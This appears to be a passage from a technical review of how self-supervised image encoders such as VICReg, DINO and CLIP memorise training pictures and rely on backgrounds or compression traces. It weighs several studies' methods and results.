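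Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing one encoder's accuracy on background crops from its training pictures with its accuracy on crops from unseen pictures, because this needs no reference classifier. ImageNet's validation pictures could serve as the unseen ones, since they have bounding boxes and labels and the released encoders didn't train on them. The comparison would estimate average memorisation but not identify the memorised photographs. Kokhlikyan and colleagues don't report this comparison.

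### Memorisation in VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO

Kokhlikyan and colleagues first tested encoders trained on a subset of 300,000 ImageNet pictures. The ResNet-50 reference and the two-model test showed similar amounts of memorisation for VICReg and Barlow Twins, and much less for DINO. Meehan and colleagues had found the same order. The released versions, trained on all of ImageNet, ranked the same way, but each memorised less than its counterpart trained on the subset.

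The released encoders still appear to have memorised some photographs. In one example, the neighbours of a background crop in the released VICReg encoder correctly indicate a shopping cart, while the ResNet-50 and naive Bayes both predict something else. In the five pictures that VICReg memorised most strongly, the object has no clear connection to the background, and some of these pictures may be unlike anything else in ImageNet.

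To rank photographs by how strongly an encoder has memorised them, Kokhlikyan and colleagues compare the uncertainty of the two guesses:

$$\text{MemConf}(x) = \text{entropy of the classifier} - \text{entropy of the neighbours' classes}$$

The result is high when the neighbours agree on a class and the classifier gives no class a clearly higher probability than the others. The few pictures with the highest values are the most likely to be memorised. Many pictures in the middle of the range involve classes that are easy to confuse, such as two kinds of garden spider. For these, the reference may have correctly linked the background to spiders but picked the wrong kind.

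The ranking of pictures by score is more informative than the sign of the score, because the classifier's entropy and the neighbours' entropy have different maximums. The classifier assigns probabilities to 1,000 classes, so its entropy can reach about 6.9 with natural logarithms. With 100 neighbours, as in Meehan and colleagues' test, the neighbours' entropy can't exceed about 4.6. A picture with both entropies at their maximum would score +2.3, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the classifier and the encoder are equally uncertain.

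### Does more data reduce memorisation?

Meehan and colleagues found a roughly constant déjà vu score for VICReg between 100,000 and 500,000 training pictures. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found less memorisation with about 1.28 million pictures than with 300,000. Both results could be right, because a network of fixed size has limited capacity to memorise individual pictures and might reach that limit somewhere above 500,000 training pictures. But the released encoders may also differ from the versions trained on subsets in ways other than the amount of training data.

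The released encoders may have made fewer passes through their data, which alone could explain their lower scores. VICReg's score rose steeply with the number of epochs in Meehan and colleagues' experiments, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues don't state how long they trained the subset versions.

They also don't state whether they tested the projector or the backbone. Because VICReg memorises mainly in its projector, testing a subset version at the projector and the released version at the backbone would produce a large drop regardless of the amount of data. Testing both at the same layer would rule this out.

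The reference classifier is a less likely cause of the lower score. If both tests used the same pictures and classifier, they subtracted the same number from the target encoder's accuracy, so the score could fall only if the encoder identified fewer objects from their backgrounds. Correlations learned from the extra data should have raised the score, since an encoder trained on all of ImageNet has seen more kitchens, for example, than a classifier trained on 300,000 pictures. Because the score fell anyway, memorisation may have fallen by more than the score suggests.

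The public pictures could also affect the results, because the released encoders had trained on them and the subset versions had not. The released encoders may have learned to associate each public picture with its own background. A crop of water from the swan photograph might then land near public pictures with similar water, regardless of the objects in them. The encoder would identify the swan less often, even if it had learned to associate that water with that swan.

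Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that the larger training set lowered the encoders' generalisation error. If this means a smaller performance gap between training and new backgrounds, it mostly restates the finding, because average memorisation measures that gap. They also note that the share of memorised pictures can't exceed the predictor's error rate on new data. But even good predictors predict the wrong object for most backgrounds, so this limit is too high to explain the difference.

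The released encoders' lower scores are reliable, but more data is only one possible explanation for them. Training the same encoder on 300,000, 600,000 and 1.28 million pictures for the same number of epochs, and testing the same layer each time, would show how much of the difference comes from the amount of data.

### CLIP and its captions

Random crops are not the main source of associations in CLIP, because it is trained to match a picture with a caption instead of with another crop. Kokhlikyan and colleagues changed Jayaraman and colleagues' caption-based test by replacing the second CLIP model with a language model that finds public pictures with similar captions. For a CLIP model trained on 40 million captioned pictures, the two versions gave similar scores of about 0.06 to 0.07 when they used 10 neighbours and predicted 10 objects per picture. When they used 100 neighbours and predicted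 all objects, one of the two scores each version gives was 0.05 with a CLIP reference but about 0.2 with the language model, so the agreement depends on the settings. A released CLIP model trained on 15 million other pictures scored about 0.07 in the first setting, so it doesn't show the lower memorisation found in released VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO. *Captured by Captions* proposes CLIPMem, which compares how well a picture matches its caption in a model that trained on the pair and in one that didn't. In a model trained with some deliberately wrong captions, the pairs with wrong captions scored 0.586 on average and the correct pairs 0.440. The text encoder contributed more to memorisation than the image encoder. CLIPMem requires two trained models, so it can't test a released model on its own.

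### Backgrounds in newer encoders

Neither Meehan and colleagues nor Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured memorisation in DINOv3 or its predecessor, DINOv2. The one-model test would be hard to apply to them because it requires photographs known to be in the training set, with boxes and labels. ImageNet pictures could be used if the training set included them, but the reference classifier would be a poor match. An encoder trained on 1.7 billion pictures can learn correlations that a classifier trained on 300,000 cannot, and the test would count many of those correlations as memorisation.

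Other studies have tested newer encoders for shortcuts that hold across many pictures. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, planned to use Waterbirds with three encoders: DINOv2, a vision transformer trained with labels, and SigLIP, which trains on captions. They wanted to know whether switching off features related to the background would correct a classifier that had learned to rely on it. Their score was

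$$\text{SCR} = \frac{\text{accuracy after switching off} - \text{original accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with balanced training} - \text{original accuracy}}$$

They dropped the score because none of the three encoders seemed to have learned the link between birds and backgrounds. That would make the score noisy, because its denominator is the accuracy gained from balanced training, which would be small. If the original accuracy is 95% and balanced training gives 96%, the denominator is one percentage point, and a chance change of half a point in the numerator moves the score by 0.5.

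This remark is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because Dhimoila and colleagues made it in an appendix to explain a missing score, and they don't report accuracies or explain the result. It fits Hamidieh and colleagues' finding that encoders trained on ImageNet did much better on Waterbirds than those trained on Waterbirds alone. If an encoder represents birds clearly, the classifier is less likely to rely on the water, even if the embedding also contains it. The encoders trained with labels and captions behaved like DINOv2, so the result can't be traced to random crops or to the way DINOv2 uses them.

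Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measured reliance on surroundings directly, using the original DINO. The kind of vision transformer they tested splits an image into 196 square patches and can process it with some of them missing. They deleted one patch at a time and recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell. They divided the largest fall from a patch outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall from a patch inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box. A second ratio compares the average falls outside and inside the box.

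The table gives the mean ratios for the 26,317 ImageNet validation pictures that all three models classified correctly and for the 12,458 that at least one got wrong. It excludes 11,221 pictures in which the box covers nearly the whole picture.

| Pictures | Ratio | Trained with labels | DINO | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models correct | largest fall | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| All models correct | average fall | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
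| At least one wrong | largest fall | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| At least one wrong | average fall | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

DINO is the only one of the three that trains by matching crops, and it relied least on patches outside the box. If matching crops were the main cause of reliance on backgrounds, DINO should have relied on these patches most. When all models were correct, the masked autoencoder relied on them most, although filling in hidden patches should make an encoder less likely to associate an object with its surroundings.

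However, the test is poorly suited to backgrounds like water. If a lake fills 100 patches, deleting one leaves 99, and the model's confidence may barely change even if it depends heavily on the lake. The test is better at finding cues concentrated in a small area, such as the watermarks that Kang and colleagues found in some pictures. DINO's low ratios could therefore mean that it doesn't use backgrounds, or that it uses them in a way that deleting a single patch doesn't reveal. The ratios also depend on the classifier on top of each encoder.

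A box also doesn't always contain everything relevant to identifying the object. In DINO, the classes with the highest ratios among correctly classified pictures include ping-pong balls (4.83), space bars (3.69) and pucks (3.26). A distant ball may fill a single patch, so the model has to use the players or the table. Pictures of space bars are often nearly identical to pictures of whole keyboards, and the rest of the keyboard counts as outside the box. In these classes, a high ratio may reflect ImageNet's labeling as much as a fault in the encoder.

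Kang and colleagues credit DINO's result to its student and teacher networks but didn't test this explanation. DINO also differs from the other two models in its crops, colour changes and loss. Finding out what the crops contribute would require retraining DINO with different crops and repeating the original test.

Reliance on surroundings also appears in multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) found in *SpurLens* that Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but only 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. The model also reported hydrants that weren't there seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. They found biases of this kind in the vision encoder alone, too. The comparison varies the surroundings in the test pictures but not the training, so it doesn't show whether cropping contributed.

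### Camera and compression traces

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. Cameras and image files leave faint traces in the pixels, for example from the lens aperture or JPEG compression. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) examined how encoders come to use such traces.

They first trained a ResNet-50 with labels on ImageNet pictures that they had recompressed with 22 different JPEG settings. They assigned each class one setting and varied the share of its pictures that received it. As this share grew, the network encoded the settings more clearly, and at high shares it became worse at recognising objects in ordinary test pictures. It also became better at identifying the camera's make and whether a picture had been resized, although neither had been linked to the classes. The network had apparently learned to use faint pixel traces in general.

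To measure how much such traces interfere with recognition, Stojnić and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour classifier twice. In one run, pictures of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test picture and all others had a different one. In the other, they reversed this. An encoder that ignored compression would score the same both times, so the difference in accuracy measures how sensitive an encoder is to compression.

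Stojnić and colleagues report that encoders of the DINO family are less sensitive than encoders trained with labels or captions, but not immune. They attribute the lower sensitivity to training without labels and captions, which can be correlated with camera settings. The colour changes and blurring used in DINOv2's training may also help. When they added colour distortion, blur and conversion to grey to the labelled training of a ResNet-50, its sensitivity fell sharply. Its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on drawings and other stylised pictures, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches.

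The sensitivity that remains in DINO encoders may come from matching views. Two views of one photograph share a camera and a compression setting, which leave traces in the pixels that help the network match the views, much as tint did in SimCLR. Stojnić and colleagues give this explanation but report no experiment that isolates it. The shortcut doesn't require cropping, because two views of the same rectangle also share the traces, but cropping could make them more useful. When one crop shows a swan and the other only water, the traces are among the few things the two have in common. Recompressing each view with its own random JPEG setting during training would remove part of this clue and show how much the network relied on it.
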